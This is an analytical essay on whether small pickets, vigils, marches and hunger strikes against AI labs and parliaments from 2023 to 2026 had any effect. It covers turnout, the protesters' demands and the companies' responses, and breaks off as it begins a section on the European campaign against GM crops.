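# Whether small pickets and vigils at AI labs and parliaments achieve anything

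## What a small protest is and what it could achieve

Since 2023, people who fear that artificial intelligence (AI) could end in catastrophe have gathered outside parliaments and the offices of AI companies to demand that development slow down or stop. The crowds are usually small. Two people attended the first protest by the British branch of PauseAI, a campaign group, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023, as one of them recalled in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). A rally in San Francisco in September 2026 drew only about two dozen people, even though AI was widely covered in the news, according to *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026).

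PauseAI says in its guide for organisers that a protest with a single participant can have a big impact, especially if journalists cover it. A sceptic would answer that a company with billions of dollars at stake has no reason to mind thirty people on the pavement, and that a small crowd may only show how few people care. These claims about cause and effect are hard to check, partly because "impact" can mean several different things.

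### Pickets, vigils, marches and blockades

A small protest is a lawful public gathering of roughly one to a hundred people, though the upper limit is only a convention. De Simone's *A future worth fighting for* counts close to 100 participants at the rally that PauseAI's American sister organisation held in front of the US Capitol in April 2026, which puts that rally at the top of the range.

A picket is a small protest, usually lasting a few hours, outside the organisation whose conduct the protesters want to change. In a labour dispute, the word means strikers trying to turn other workers away. An AI picket involves no strike, and the company carries on as normal. The picketers' advantage is their location, since employees walk past them on the way to lunch and the company's logo appears in photographs of the protest.

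A vigil is a quiet presence that people keep up or repeat at one place over days, months or years. Sometimes one person does it alone. Persistence has to make up for the lack of a crowd. A vigil can also take the form of a hunger strike, which is physically hard on the protester. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 Elliot Callender, aged 22, reached the tenth day of a hunger strike outside the San Francisco headquarters of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

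A march differs from a picket or vigil because it moves through a city and needs enough people to fill a street. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, put attendance at the AI march of July 2026 in the low hundreds. The marchers went from OpenAI's office to Anthropic's with a marching band and took up the middle of the road. Even that is tiny compared with a mass march of tens or hundreds of thousands, which a politician can see as a block of votes.

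A blockade differs from a picket in that it physically gets in the way, usually illegally, but it need not be larger. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) describes how thirteen students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours in August 2026 before they were removed. Many lawful pickets are larger and last longer. Wynd Kaufmyn, 69, who had blocked the entrance to OpenAI's San Francisco office with other activists, was sentenced to 14 days in jail after a jury rejected the argument that the danger justified the offence, according to *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), a report from the Israeli news site ynet.

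Blockaders can hope to get results without persuading anybody. An organiser writing in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024) wanted a sit-in at the company's gate both to make trouble for OpenAI and to draw public attention. Picketers don't block the entrance, so they can only hope to draw attention. Arrests are also more newsworthy than placards. A successful blockade would therefore be weak evidence that a picket of the same size will work.

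### The groups and their demands

Street protest is a change for the people who worry most about AI. According to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), the movement used to take an insider approach, working with labs, research centres and think tanks, and was wary of campaigning in public, partly because its members wanted to be taken seriously.

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023 (Goldman 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). It uses protest and volunteer lobbying to seek a worldwide halt to work on the most powerful AI models until people know how to build them safely and under democratic control. Its code of conduct commits protesters to nonviolence and to obeying the law. PauseAI US, a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore, also rejects lawbreaking.

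Stop AI practises civil disobedience, meaning open, deliberate and nonviolent lawbreaking. Two former PauseAI participants started it in 2024 after Elmore expelled them over this issue, and Stop AI says it removed both in 2025. The group wants governments to permanently ban smarter-than-human AI and destroy existing general-purpose models at or above the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

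Stop the AI Race organises marches and rallies in San Francisco. It asks the head of every major AI lab to commit publicly to pausing development of more powerful models if every other major lab credibly does the same. In September 2026 its organiser, Michael Trazzi, added a demand that San Francisco's mayor and Board of Supervisors declare an "AI Emergency" and enforce a pause within the city (*Michael Trazzi's quick takes*).

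Some of these demands could be met much sooner than others, which affects how a protest can be judged. A chief executive could make a conditional promise in an afternoon, so observers can see whether a picket that asks for one has succeeded. PauseAI (2024) proposed a treaty for all UN member states, with an international agency to approve large training runs. A single picket will not produce such a treaty. Picketers with that goal can hope at most for an intermediate result, and judging their protest then means deciding whether that result was worth having.

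### What "achieving anything" can mean

At least five results could count:

- the public or the press pays attention to the issue;
- people change their opinion about it;
- officials pay attention, for instance when a legislator asks for a briefing or questions a minister;
- a company or a legislature takes a decision that it would not otherwise have taken;
- the organisation behind the protest comes out stronger, with more members, money or experience.

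The first two are easy to confuse. Salience is how prominent an issue is in people's minds, not which side they take. Someone may tell a pollster that AI companies should slow down and then not think about it again for a year. The issue has low salience for that person, and another argument for slowing down would change nothing. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* argues that most people already want slower development and that part of what is missing is urgency. If that is right, a picket that changes nobody's mind could still be useful by reminding people of what they already believe, and a poll that found no change of opinion afterwards would have measured the wrong thing.

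Success at one of these may not lead to the next. A newspaper story may reach only readers who already agree. A voter may come to support a pause but still choose a candidate based on taxes. A legislator may take up the cause and lose the vote. Companies can also make sympathetic statements without making a decision. Sloan quoted a post from the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, which said "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did so too. Trazzi objected that expecting to do something is not committing to do it. The post fits better under attention than under decisions, though an optimist could classify it as a decision.

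Suppose, for illustration, that a protest has to win press attention, shift opinion, interest officials and produce a decision, in that order, and that each step succeeds one time in three. The whole sequence would succeed about once in eighty attempts. Those are poor odds for a single protest, but less discouraging for a campaign that can hold many cheaply. Not every protest has to go through the whole sequence, either. A legislator who meets the protesters outside parliament doesn't need a newspaper to learn about them, and a group can gain members even when nobody else notices the protest.

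### Four routes, and thirty people outside an office

In a simple case, thirty people stand outside an AI company's office for two hours on a weekday, hold signs, listen to a speech or two and go home. This might have an effect in four ways, each of which depends on a different condition.

The most familiar way for a protest to work is through numbers. A large enough crowd can vote a politician out, boycott a product, stop work or bring a city centre to a halt, and those in charge know it. Stop AI's written plan relies on this. The group hopes to draw 3.5 percent of the US population, roughly twelve million people, into peaceful protest. Thirty people can do none of these things, so their numbers help only if an onlooker treats them as a sample and infers that each one stands for hundreds who share the view and stayed at home. A legislator might well reason like that about thirty voters from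 a marginal district, but it is harder to see why a company with a vast number of customers would.

Press coverage is the obvious way to reach more people. Perhaps a few hundred people walk past thirty protesters in two hours, while a news report can reach many thousands. But a journalist has to hear about the protest in time, which is why PauseAI tells organisers to contact reporters 24 to 48 hours ahead. An editor then has to run the story, and the story has to include the demand, which it may well not. The summary of Torrez's report on the September rally described the protesters as expressing "disapproval of artificial intelligence", although the organisers had called for the city to declare an emergency. PauseAI also advises photographers to crop pictures closely so that the crowd looks denser, so its organisers evidently suspect that a visibly sparse crowd does them no good. PauseAI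 says small protests get good coverage because the subject is relatively new. If so, that advantage should shrink as the subject gets older.

The thirty might instead show commitment. A costly signal is an act that carries information because people who cared less would not do it. Anyone can click on a petition, so a click reveals little. Giving up a weekday afternoon reveals somewhat more, and going ten days without food reveals a great deal more. This works only if someone with influence sees the act, understands what the protesters gave up or risked, and cares what these particular people think, so it matters who the thirty are. Thirty of the company's own engineers, standing where their managers can see them, show more commitment than thirty students with a free afternoon because the engineers are risking their jobs. The company would also struggle to replace them.

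Recruitment is the only route that works even if nobody in the building notices the protest. The thirty protesters meet each other, swap numbers and perhaps come back; a few passers-by take a flyer and one of them joins. PauseAI's guide recommends drinks afterwards to help people bond. The group grows only if more people join than leave. If five of the thirty never return and each event brings in eight newcomers, the next picket has thirty-three people. If each event brings in only three, the next picket has twenty-eight, and the group will slowly die out if this continues. Recruitment may also help years later, when a trigger event (an accident, a scandal or a decision that suddenly makes many people willing to protest) leads them to look for somebody who already knows how to organise a protest.

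The routes can help each other, since a news story may bring recruits and a hunger strike may bring reporters. They can also conflict, because whatever makes a protest odd enough to photograph may put off people who might have joined.

### Telling an effect from a coincidence

Suppose the company announces stricter safety rules a month after the picket. The two events are correlated, but whether the picket caused the announcement depends on the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the protest. If the company had already settled on the rules before the picket, the thirty people changed nothing. A picket may also have had an effect even if the company does nothing afterwards, because the company might otherwise have weakened its existing rules.

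Nobody can observe what would have happened without a protest, and timing can mislead, as the AI protests of September 2026 show. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, endorsed slowing down the AI race that month before a protest march in San Francisco, as Barmann (2026) noted in *Tuesday Morning Topline* two days before the march. Listing the two events together as achievements would wrongly suggest that the march led to the endorsement. If anything, Amodei influenced the march. Trazzi explained that Stop the AI Race had called it because the federal government had not answered appeals from Amodei and from OpenAI's Sam Altman. An earlier march, in July, could in principle have influenced Amodei, but so could many other things that happened that summer.

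The effect of the April rally in Washington is also hard to isolate, because volunteers from 18 states met their representatives in Congress as part of the same gathering. If one of those representatives later supports a treaty, the timing won't show whether the rally, the meeting or neither was the reason. Researchers who study larger protests get around this problem by looking for cases in which bad weather or another chance event made some crowds smaller than others.

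In London that September, tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's British campaign within days, and campaigners demonstrated outside Downing Street. The demonstration did not produce the sign-ups, which Joseph Miller, the group's director, attributed to the news, and above all to a public warning by the researcher Jacob Coxon that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. But Miller was also one of the two people who had stood outside Google DeepMind in 2023. Whether the campaign would have existed without that protest is also a counterfactual question, and comparing sign-ups before and after a demonstration cannot answer it.

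## The AI protests of 2023 to 2026 and what followed them

PauseAI's earliest protests took place in May 2023. It lists four days of protest at Google DeepMind in London from 19 May, a protest at OpenAI in San Francisco on 20 May and another at Microsoft in Brussels on 23 May. The two protesters in London put up a table and a banner and handed out academic papers and chocolate brownies, according to Valentine Jones in *Warning… ‘governments are racing ahead’ with AI*.

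The Brussels protest is the best documented of these. In *The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels*, an article for Politico, Volpicelli (2023) counted five people outside Microsoft's lobbying office, where the company was hosting an event on AI. PauseAI (2023) had called the protest to demand that governments, particularly the EU, hold a summit on the risks of AI and pause development until they were ready. Microsoft told Politico in a statement that it was optimistic about AI and that everyone who builds or uses it has "a collective obligation to do so responsibly". The words Volpicelli quoted addressed neither demand. Joep Meindertsma, PauseAI's founder, had also arranged to see a European Commission official that day, but the meeting did not go ahead as planned.

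Half of the Brussels demand was met within six months, when the British government hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The five protesters don't deserve credit for this, because members of the European Parliament had already pushed for an international conference on AI the month before the protest, as Volpicelli noted at the time.

### Protests timed for the summits

PauseAI then began to schedule protests around these summits. On 21 October 2023 it held its first coordinated international protest. Organisers announced seven locations in six countries in one notice, but in a press release PauseAI (2023) promised protests in eight countries, in cities including San Francisco, London, The Hague, Jerusalem, Melbourne and Ottawa. The day before the protest, Foot (2023) reported in *New Pause AI demand for moratorium* that the group was calling it its "biggest protest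 yet". Campaign for AI Safety (2023), an allied group, later confirmed that the protests had taken place but gave no attendance figures for any city.

PauseAI UK's own account still gives a rough upper limit on attendance. The group says that none of its protests before about spring 2025 drew as many as 50 people, and that London has consistently had bigger AI protests than any other city. If both statements are right, the whole international day can hardly have involved more than a few hundred people, and it probably involved far fewer. By the same account, fewer than 50 people attended the London part of the next international protest, which PauseAI held in May 2024 before the second summit, in Seoul.

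The summits did not produce the pause the protesters wanted. At the Seoul summit, AI companies made voluntary promises about safety testing, which PauseAI had not been campaigning for but soon found useful.

The third summit was in Paris in February 2025. On the Sunday before it, around 20 people gathered in Parliament Square in London to ask for a treaty to pause AI development, according to Valentine Jones. A leaked draft of the summit statement had already shown little progress on safety, and the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, did not attend. The protesters were in a different country from the summit, which was not negotiating a treaty, so it is hard to see who could have granted their request.

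### Google DeepMind, June 2025

PauseAI's next London protest had a much narrower demand. In Seoul, Google had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, pledging to test its models rigorously, consider outside evaluations as appropriate and be open about the process, including any role for governments. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most advanced model at the time, without a testing report. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* reports that Google published a short "model card" about a month later, with some internal results and no mention of external evaluation. It also reports that Google later added a reference to "external testers" without identifying them, and would not answer when Fortune magazine asked whether any government had been involved.

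On 30 June 2025 protesters gathered outside Google DeepMind's London headquarters and held a mock trial of the company. They wanted Google to do three things:

- count a model as deployed once the public can use it;
- publish a timetable for the safety reports on all future models;
- state, for each model, which government agencies and outside bodies had tested it, and when.

PauseAI called the protest its biggest yet. Eight months later, Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* put attendance at just a few dozen. Some had probably come from abroad, because PauseAI had brought around 60 volunteers to London that month for a training conference that included a protest.

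Much of what Google had disclosed by then was not a result of the protest, because the company had published the model card and the later addition before the protest took place. Journalists and safety researchers had been asking for the report since the spring.

In August PauseAI UK published an open letter from more than 60 British politicians to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, criticising the company for failing to keep its commitments. TIME magazine, which broke the story, established that Google had not given the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release. A couple of months later Google gave the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. In December several of the signatories spoke in a parliamentary debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, where backbench members raise subjects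 without a binding vote.

The evidence for a connection is much stronger for some of these events than for others. PauseAI UK organised the letter and based it on the same complaint as the protest, so the two belong to one campaign. It also proposed the December debate, sent every MP a memo beforehand and drafted some of the speeches. Its role in the debate is well documented, but that role was lobbying, not protest. Nobody has identified a signatory who signed the letter because of the June protest outside DeepMind, and PauseAI UK does not list that protest among its main achievements of the year.

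The only evidence that the campaign affected Google's handling of Gemini 3 Pro is that, as PauseAI UK points out, early access followed the letter. The letter may well have helped, since 60 politicians and a story in TIME could embarrass a company that wants good relations with the British government. But Google had promised in Seoul to be open about testing, and could have decided to do better next time without any letter. One model withheld and one model shared are also little evidence of a change of policy. Early access would not, in any case, have met the demands for a definition of deployment or a timetable for reports. This is the best candidate so far for a case in which a picket of this size helped to influence an AI company, but the evidence is weakest for the picket's own contribution.

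### The hunger strikes of September 2025

On 1 September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, aged 45, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office, where he set up a folding chair and a chalkboard. He took only water, vitamins and electrolytes. In 2022 he had gone without food for 14 days to press the mayor of Miami-Dade County to declare a climate emergency. Days after the Anthropic strike began, Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, and Denys Sheremet started a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London.

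The hunger strikers' demands differed. Trazzi wanted DeepMind to halt if other companies also paused. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* attributes the same position to Reichstadter, but his own post, which the newspaper quotes, called on Anthropic's managers, directors and employees to stop "immediately", with no such condition. He also wanted the company to use its resources to end the global race through international negotiations, and wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives. On the first day he handed a security guard a letter asking Amodei for a meeting, and he said he would fast until he got one. He hoped to reach the staff too. "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic," he told Sheremet on a video call, after recounting how Abraham bargained with God over Sodom.

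Trazzi stopped after about a week, when he had fainted and two doctors had advised him to eat. Sheremet continued, but the London strike had ended by the time Reichstadter stopped his own after 30 days (Davis, 2026, *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*). Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge covered the strikes. Morgan (2026) reported in UnHerd that neither company responded. Reichstadter ended his strike without getting the meeting he wanted.

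The clearest result of Reichstadter's hunger strike was Trazzi's, which Morgan describes as inspired by it. Trazzi went on to organise the Stop the AI Race marches of 2026, which Reichstadter joined. It isn't possible to say how much of this would have happened without Reichstadter's fast, because both men were already committed enough to go without food.

Stop AI, the civil disobedience group that Reichstadter had helped found and had since left, ended the year more quietly. Its members held a one-time gathering, which they called "A Vigil for Humanity", outside San Francisco City Hall, away from the companies the group usually confronts. They stood with lanterns and prayed for everyone's safety, including that of people who work at AI companies.

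### Larger crowds in early 2026

PauseAI began 2026 with a demonstration outside the European Parliament in Brussels on 23 February. It advertised a large black box, representing AI systems that nobody can see into, and demanded EU-led negotiations for a treaty to pause the most advanced AI (PauseAI, 2026). About 80 people had come to Brussels for a training weekend that ended with the demonstration, which gives a rough idea of the likely turnout.

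The responses from politicians that PauseAI reports from that weekend came from a conference inside the European Parliament, which eight members attended. One of them, Saskia Bricmont, agreed with PauseAI's position but asked for more public support. Brando Benifei, one of the two members who had steered the EU's AI Act through Parliament, suggested extending the code of practice for general-purpose AI towards conditional limits on development. The protesters outside may have made the conference look less like an ordinary lobbying event, but members who accepted an invitation to hear a well-known professor would probably have gone without the protest.

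Five days later, on 28 February, PauseAI UK and a new group called Pull the Plug marched through the King's Cross area of London, past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. They wanted the heads of the leading AI companies to publicly support a pause. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 marchers in its press release but wrote elsewhere on its website that around 500 had marched. According to Transformer, about 300 people were there at the peak, and Pull the Plug's figure of 500 covered the whole day, including an indoor assembly after the march. Three hundred is therefore the better estimate for the march itself. Many had come because of data centres, water use or the livelihoods of illustrators rather than extinction, so fewer than 300 would have marched for a pause alone.

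The march was much larger than a small protest, and it was the only protest PauseAI UK listed among its results for the year. The other results were the letter to Hassabis, two conferences it ran for PauseAI's global organisation, a film screening in Parliament, the Westminster Hall debate and a book launch party. PauseAI UK reports that its attendance has doubled roughly every seven months, and a later section covers possible reasons.

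Futurism reported that nearly 200 people demonstrated outside Anthropic in San Francisco in March 2026, then marched to OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They demanded that Amodei publicly commit to a pause. Trazzi called it the biggest AI safety protest in US history. If he is right, every earlier one in the country drew fewer than 200 people.

At the Capitol rally in April, PauseAI US asked for a treaty between the United States and China to halt the most advanced AI work. It also wanted members of Congress to speak publicly about extinction risk and support a bill, the AI Risk Evaluation Act. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* (2026), a participant's account, describes a well-run protest that was good for solidarity among participants but attracted limited attention from anyone else. The participant had more hope for the meetings with congressional staff, who asked useful questions,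 but found those meetings hard to evaluate too.

The San Francisco march on July 11 also went to Google DeepMind's office, according to *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco* (Hunter, 2026). Hunter and Sloan both put the crowd in the hundreds.

### Small crowds again in the autumn

Attendance did not keep growing from one event to the next. The two dozen people Torrez reported on 17 September had gathered outside Dreamforce, a technology conference, on a Thursday morning. The July march had been on a Saturday, and a weekday rally excludes most people with jobs.

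The walkouts of 20 October had far more organisation behind them. Irreplaceable, a nonprofit founded in August by climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions, called on people across the United States to leave work or class and demand a freeze on AI development while Congress wrote rules. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 22 partner organisations, including the Women's March, the Sunrise Movement and National Nurses United. Rallies took place across 50 cities and college campuses, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). But KQED's reporter found about two dozen people outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco, so the number of rallies is a poor guide to how many people took part.

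A bigger crowd of over 100 people rallied outside Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November, the day of its stock market debut, and police arrested around four, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026). *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) also reported arrests. Some of the protesters wanted Anthropic and its rivals to ban recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own more capable successor. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September, was in the crowd. The coverage is a poor guide to how much an ordinary picket would get, because the protest was at the upper edge of what counts as small and business reporters were already writing about the company that day.

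### The hunger strike at Anthropic, November and December 2026

Callender's hunger strike outside the same building began on 23 November and was still under way on 2 December. A photograph in Pho's report shows his sign reading "Day 8" on 30 November, which confirms the starting date. A second protester, Sky Parker, joined him, planning to fast for four days. On Thanksgiving, several supporters sat down with Callender at a table of empty plates.

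Davis presents Callender's terms as a list of demands. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) makes clear that any one of eight conditions would end the strike, which makes it much easier to satisfy. Four of the eight are things that a company or a government could do:

- Anthropic puts a notice headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products;
- Anthropic stops all AI research, development and training, and spends at least 80 percent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty;
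- governments ratify a treaty that halts AI research, development and training;
- California or the federal government uses executive powers to stop recursive self-improvement within the country.

The other four are reasons for Callender to give up: failing health, a collapse of civil infrastructure lasting more than 72 hours, a credible new theory of how agents make decisions, or a better use for his time.

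The notice is the only one of these that Anthropic could realistically grant. TechSpot notes that the company had already warned investors of the same danger in its share prospectus, so Callender was in effect asking it to warn its customers too. That was still a lot to ask of a company that had just gone public. He planned to take the same demand to OpenAI if he succeeded. Anthropic did not immediately respond when Davis asked for comment.

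### Turnout and response

The table lists the main protests and who supplied each attendance figure. It leaves out the many early pickets for which PauseAI recorded only a date and place.

| Date and place | Attendance and who gave it | Main demand | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 May 2023, Microsoft, Brussels | 5 (Volpicelli) | A summit on AI risk and a pause | General statement from Microsoft; Commission meeting postponed |
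| 21 October 2023, several countries | Under 50 in London (PauseAI UK) | A ban on building superintelligence | No ban at the Bletchley Park summit |
| May 2024, several countries | Under 50 in London (PauseAI UK) | An international pause | No pause at the Seoul summit; companies made voluntary promises |
| 9 February 2025, Parliament Square, London | About 20 (Valentine Jones) | A treaty to pause AI | No treaty at the Paris summit |
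| 30 June 2025, Google DeepMind, London | A few dozen (Transformer) | Prompt, open reports on safety tests | Politicians' letter in August; early access to Gemini 3 Pro for the UK institute |
| September 2025, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | 3 hunger strikers (The San Francisco Standard) | An immediate halt (Anthropic); a conditional one (DeepMind) | No response from either company (Morgan) |
| 28 February 2026, London march | Over 300 (PauseAI) | Chief executives to back a pause | No joint commitment |
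| March 2026, San Francisco march | Nearly 200 (Futurism) | Amodei to commit to a pause | No commitment |
| April 2026, US Capitol | Close to 100 (De Simone) | A treaty with China | Meetings with congressional staff; no treaty |
| 11 July 2026, San Francisco march | Hundreds (Hunter) | A conditional pause by every major lab | No joint commitment |
| 17 September 2026, Dreamforce, San Francisco | About 24 (Torrez) | A city AI emergency | No reported declaration |
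| 20 October 2026, OpenAI, San Francisco | About 24 (KQED) | A freeze while Congress writes rules | No freeze |
| 19 November 2026, Anthropic, San Francisco | Over 100 (KQED) | A ban on recursive self-improvement | Around four arrests; no ban |
| From 23 November 2026, Anthropic, San Francisco | 1, joined by a second (TechSpot) | A warning on products, or a halt | No immediate response (Davis) |

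### Conceded, acknowledged and ignored

No company or government on this list has adopted a pause or cited a protest as its reason for any action. Google's early access for the AI Security Institute comes closest to a concession, but it concerned a promise Google had already made, and keeping that would have been easier than making a new one.

Acknowledgements are more common, and the hardest to interpret came from Hassabis. According to PauseAI, he had said by the end of February 2026 that he would support a pause in principle. Five months earlier, Trazzi and Sheremet had been on hunger strike outside his company's office, and Trazzi had been asking for a pause on condition that other companies joined in. The strike may have contributed to Hassabis's answer, but no public evidence links the two. The request was also much older than the strike. In its press material for the Bletchley Park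 protest of November 2023, PauseAI (2023) had already urged companies to "be vocal about supporting a pause in principle", and Hassabis could have met the idea in interviews, open letters or conversations with colleagues. PauseAI had every reason to claim a success, but it used the remark only to press the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to follow him.

His remark also doesn't commit Google DeepMind to anything until its competitors agree. The Anthropic Institute's statement that it would expect to slow down if others verifiably did is conditional in the same way. Both are closer to the protesters' position than Microsoft's generic reply in 2023.

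The companies mostly ignored the protests, even when a protester asked for little. Reichstadter's letter to Amodei asked for a conversation, a smaller request than any policy change in the table, but he did not get one after 30 days without food. A company may have good reason to refuse, since granting a meeting in response to a hunger strike could encourage more of them. However, another man was fasting outside the same office fourteen months later.

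## The case for holding small protests

Few organisers of small AI protests claim that a picket can change a company's course by itself. Joep Meindertsma, PauseAI's founder, has said that protests are the most visible part of its work but only a small part, and that he thinks most of its results came from volunteers lobbying privately. He spent far more time emailing and meeting politicians and journalists than protesting outside offices, and he built a tool to help volunteers write to their representatives. He thinks protests make lobbying easier because they bring in volunteers, some of whom go on to lobby, and because politicians who have seen PauseAI on the street assume its lobbyists represent a larger group.

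PauseAI makes a bolder claim in its guide for organisers, where it writes that protests "can and often will" influence public opinion, voting, corporate behaviour and policy. In an early version, PauseAI also stated that protests don't tend to lower support for their own cause unless they are violent. In the later version, it claims only that there is no evidence of such an effect.

Supporters of small protests argue that it is worth gathering thirty people when three thousand won't come, though none of them prefers a small crowd to a large one. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has said the protests are small because people who really understand the issue "tend to not like protesting", according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*

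### The argument step by step

A picket is cheap, since it needs little more than cardboard and thick markers. PauseAI's whole British operation, including its conferences and lobbying, costs around £100,000 a year, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*. A picket mainly takes time. If thirty people each give three hours, including travel, that is ninety hours they could have used to write to their MPs. The organisers answered, in the call for the October 2023 protests, *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*, that money or intellectual support can't replace turning up in person. That is convincing for a student with a free Saturday, but less so for a researcher who would otherwise have been working on the problem. If Meindertsma is right that protesters go on to become lobbyists, though, their later lobbying makes up for some of the ninety hours.

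Press coverage can then make the audience much larger than the crowd. One participant in the San Francisco protest that October guessed, in the comments on *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*, that 2,000 to 3,000 people had noticed the protesters in two hours, on foot or from cars, but wasn't sure what good this did. PauseAI also lists coverage of its 2023 activities in Wired and Politico, and the Politico article was about the five protesters in Brussels. (The list also includes Time, but that was an article PauseAI wrote itself.)

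Timing explains some of this coverage. In May 2023, many news outlets covered a protest at University College London, where OpenAI's Sam Altman was speaking. Altman was on a world tour and had met the British prime minister the day before, so editors already wanted stories about AI. The protesters got an opposing view into stories that would have run without them. For this reason, PauseAI's guide recommends choosing a date with a relevant event.

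Elmore's own argument is mostly about what people understand when they see a protest. In *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, hosted by jacobjacob in October 2023, she told Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, that people who see a protest "instantly grasp that the protestors find something unacceptable", often better than they would from a blog post weighing pros and cons. She also thinks most people assume they would be out on the streets if they knew something terrible that the public didn't, so researchers who warned of extinction and then went to work as usual were hard to believe. This is the strongest part of the case for very small protests because it depends less on turnout than the rest. Even a few protesters show that somebody is acting on the warning, though an onlooker may still wonder where the others are.

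A placard has little room for detail, and Elmore thinks it doesn't need more. Someone who reads "Pause AI" may learn nothing about how a pause would work but can still come away thinking that AI is dangerous and that there is something to support. A few weeks earlier, she had tried a narrower message outside Meta's San Francisco office, where protesters asked the company not to release its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it. Elmore was astonished by how much confusion there was, and critics on Twitter accused her of implying that foreign companies couldn't build equally powerful models. Miles was uneasy about shouting for a policy that he thought had at least a 20 percent chance of making things worse.

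### Making a pause discussable, and being ready

Supporters of protest often talk about the Overton window, the range of policies that people can propose without sounding absurd. Elmore argues that a public demand for an indefinite worldwide halt makes lesser measures, such as licensing, look moderate. She also wants companies to have to prove that a model is safe before they build it, rather than critics having to prove that it is dangerous.

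Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, compares officials who are privately worried but say nothing to someone choosing a restaurant to impress a date. That person will pick a crowded, ordinary place over an empty one with a wonderful reputation, because nobody will blame them if the crowded place disappoints. Similarly, a politician who speaks up alone about AI and turns out to be wrong takes all the blame, and a visible movement would make speaking up safer. Fournes is arguing for a large movement, however. A protest of thirty people might encourage a politician who is already close to speaking, but it gives a cautious one little protection from blame.

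Finally, PauseAI UK wants to be organised when more people start to worry about superhuman AI. It pictures the amount of evidence people need before they worry as a bell curve. As the technology improves, more people cross their threshold without any help from protesters, so the group doesn't regard persuading the public as what it does best at the moment, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*. After a serious AI accident, its volunteers would press every major newspaper to mention a global pause, and would protest daily outside Downing Street and wherever the prime minister went until talks began.

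This does not fit easily with the guide's claim that protests change opinion, and it would mean judging a picket by whether the group is more capable afterwards. The surge of sign-ups after Jacob Coxon's warning is consistent with the theory, but people signed up online, and a group with a good website and no history of pickets might have collected just as many.

Trazzi, of Stop the AI Race, accepts much of the guide's case, including that a very small group can matter, but he disagrees that one afternoon is enough. He told Transformer that a small, brief PauseAI protest he attended had frustrated him, and that the way to put pressure on a company is to come every day and be annoying. He tried to do that with his hunger strike outside Google DeepMind.

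### The European campaign against genetically modified crops

In 2023, Charlie Harrison made the most detailed historical argument for small AI protests, after 70 to 80 hours of reading about genetically modified (GM) crops in Europe and a survey of six historians. Harrison disclosed having taken part in several AI protests. GM crops seemed a good comparison because powerful companies were promoting a profitable new technology and, unlike with nuclear power, no accident had shown it to be dangerous.

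Activists had questioned GM crops since the 1980s without much effect, but in the second half of the 1990s they began using a wider range of tactics. A small group dressed as superheroes took over the headquarters of Monsanto, the largest GM seed company, and others protested naked at the World Food Summit. Activists blocked ships carrying GM produce and destroyed crops in trial fields, while Friends of the Earth handed out leaflets and lobbied supermarkets.

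Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM crops rose from 46 to 65 percent in France, from 51 to 81 percent in Greece and from 33 to 51 percent in Britain. Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, dropped GM ingredients in 1998. Marks & Spencer, Sainsbury, Safeway and Tesco did the same in 1999, according to *Exploring the GMO narrative through labeling*. In June 1999 the EU's environment ministers stopped approving new GM products until stricter rules were in place. Lawyers call this a de facto moratorium because no law banned approvals. Benedikt Haerlin of Greenpeace, quoted in edie's news report *EU*, expected the decision to keep new products out for up to two years, but approvals did not resume until early 2004.

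The effect on farming lasted even longer. According to *Impacts of the EU GMO regulatory framework for plant genome editing*, the EU approved only two GM crops for cultivation in more than two decades of commercial GM planting worldwide. A court later annulled one of the approvals, and nine countries effectively banned the other crop.

Harrison found no GM protest in the late 1990s that drew tens of thousands of people, and concluded that a campaign can change opinion and policy without large crowds. This one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that small protests must fail, but it is much weaker evidence of how often they succeed. It also supports small groups in general more than it supports pickets, because the GM campaigners took over an office, blocked a ship and trampled a field, which goes well beyond gathering lawfully on a pavement. Crop destruction didn't need publicity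 to have an effect, because it made trials more expensive, and the number of field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. PauseAI's code of conduct rules out anything similar.

### What else stopped the crops

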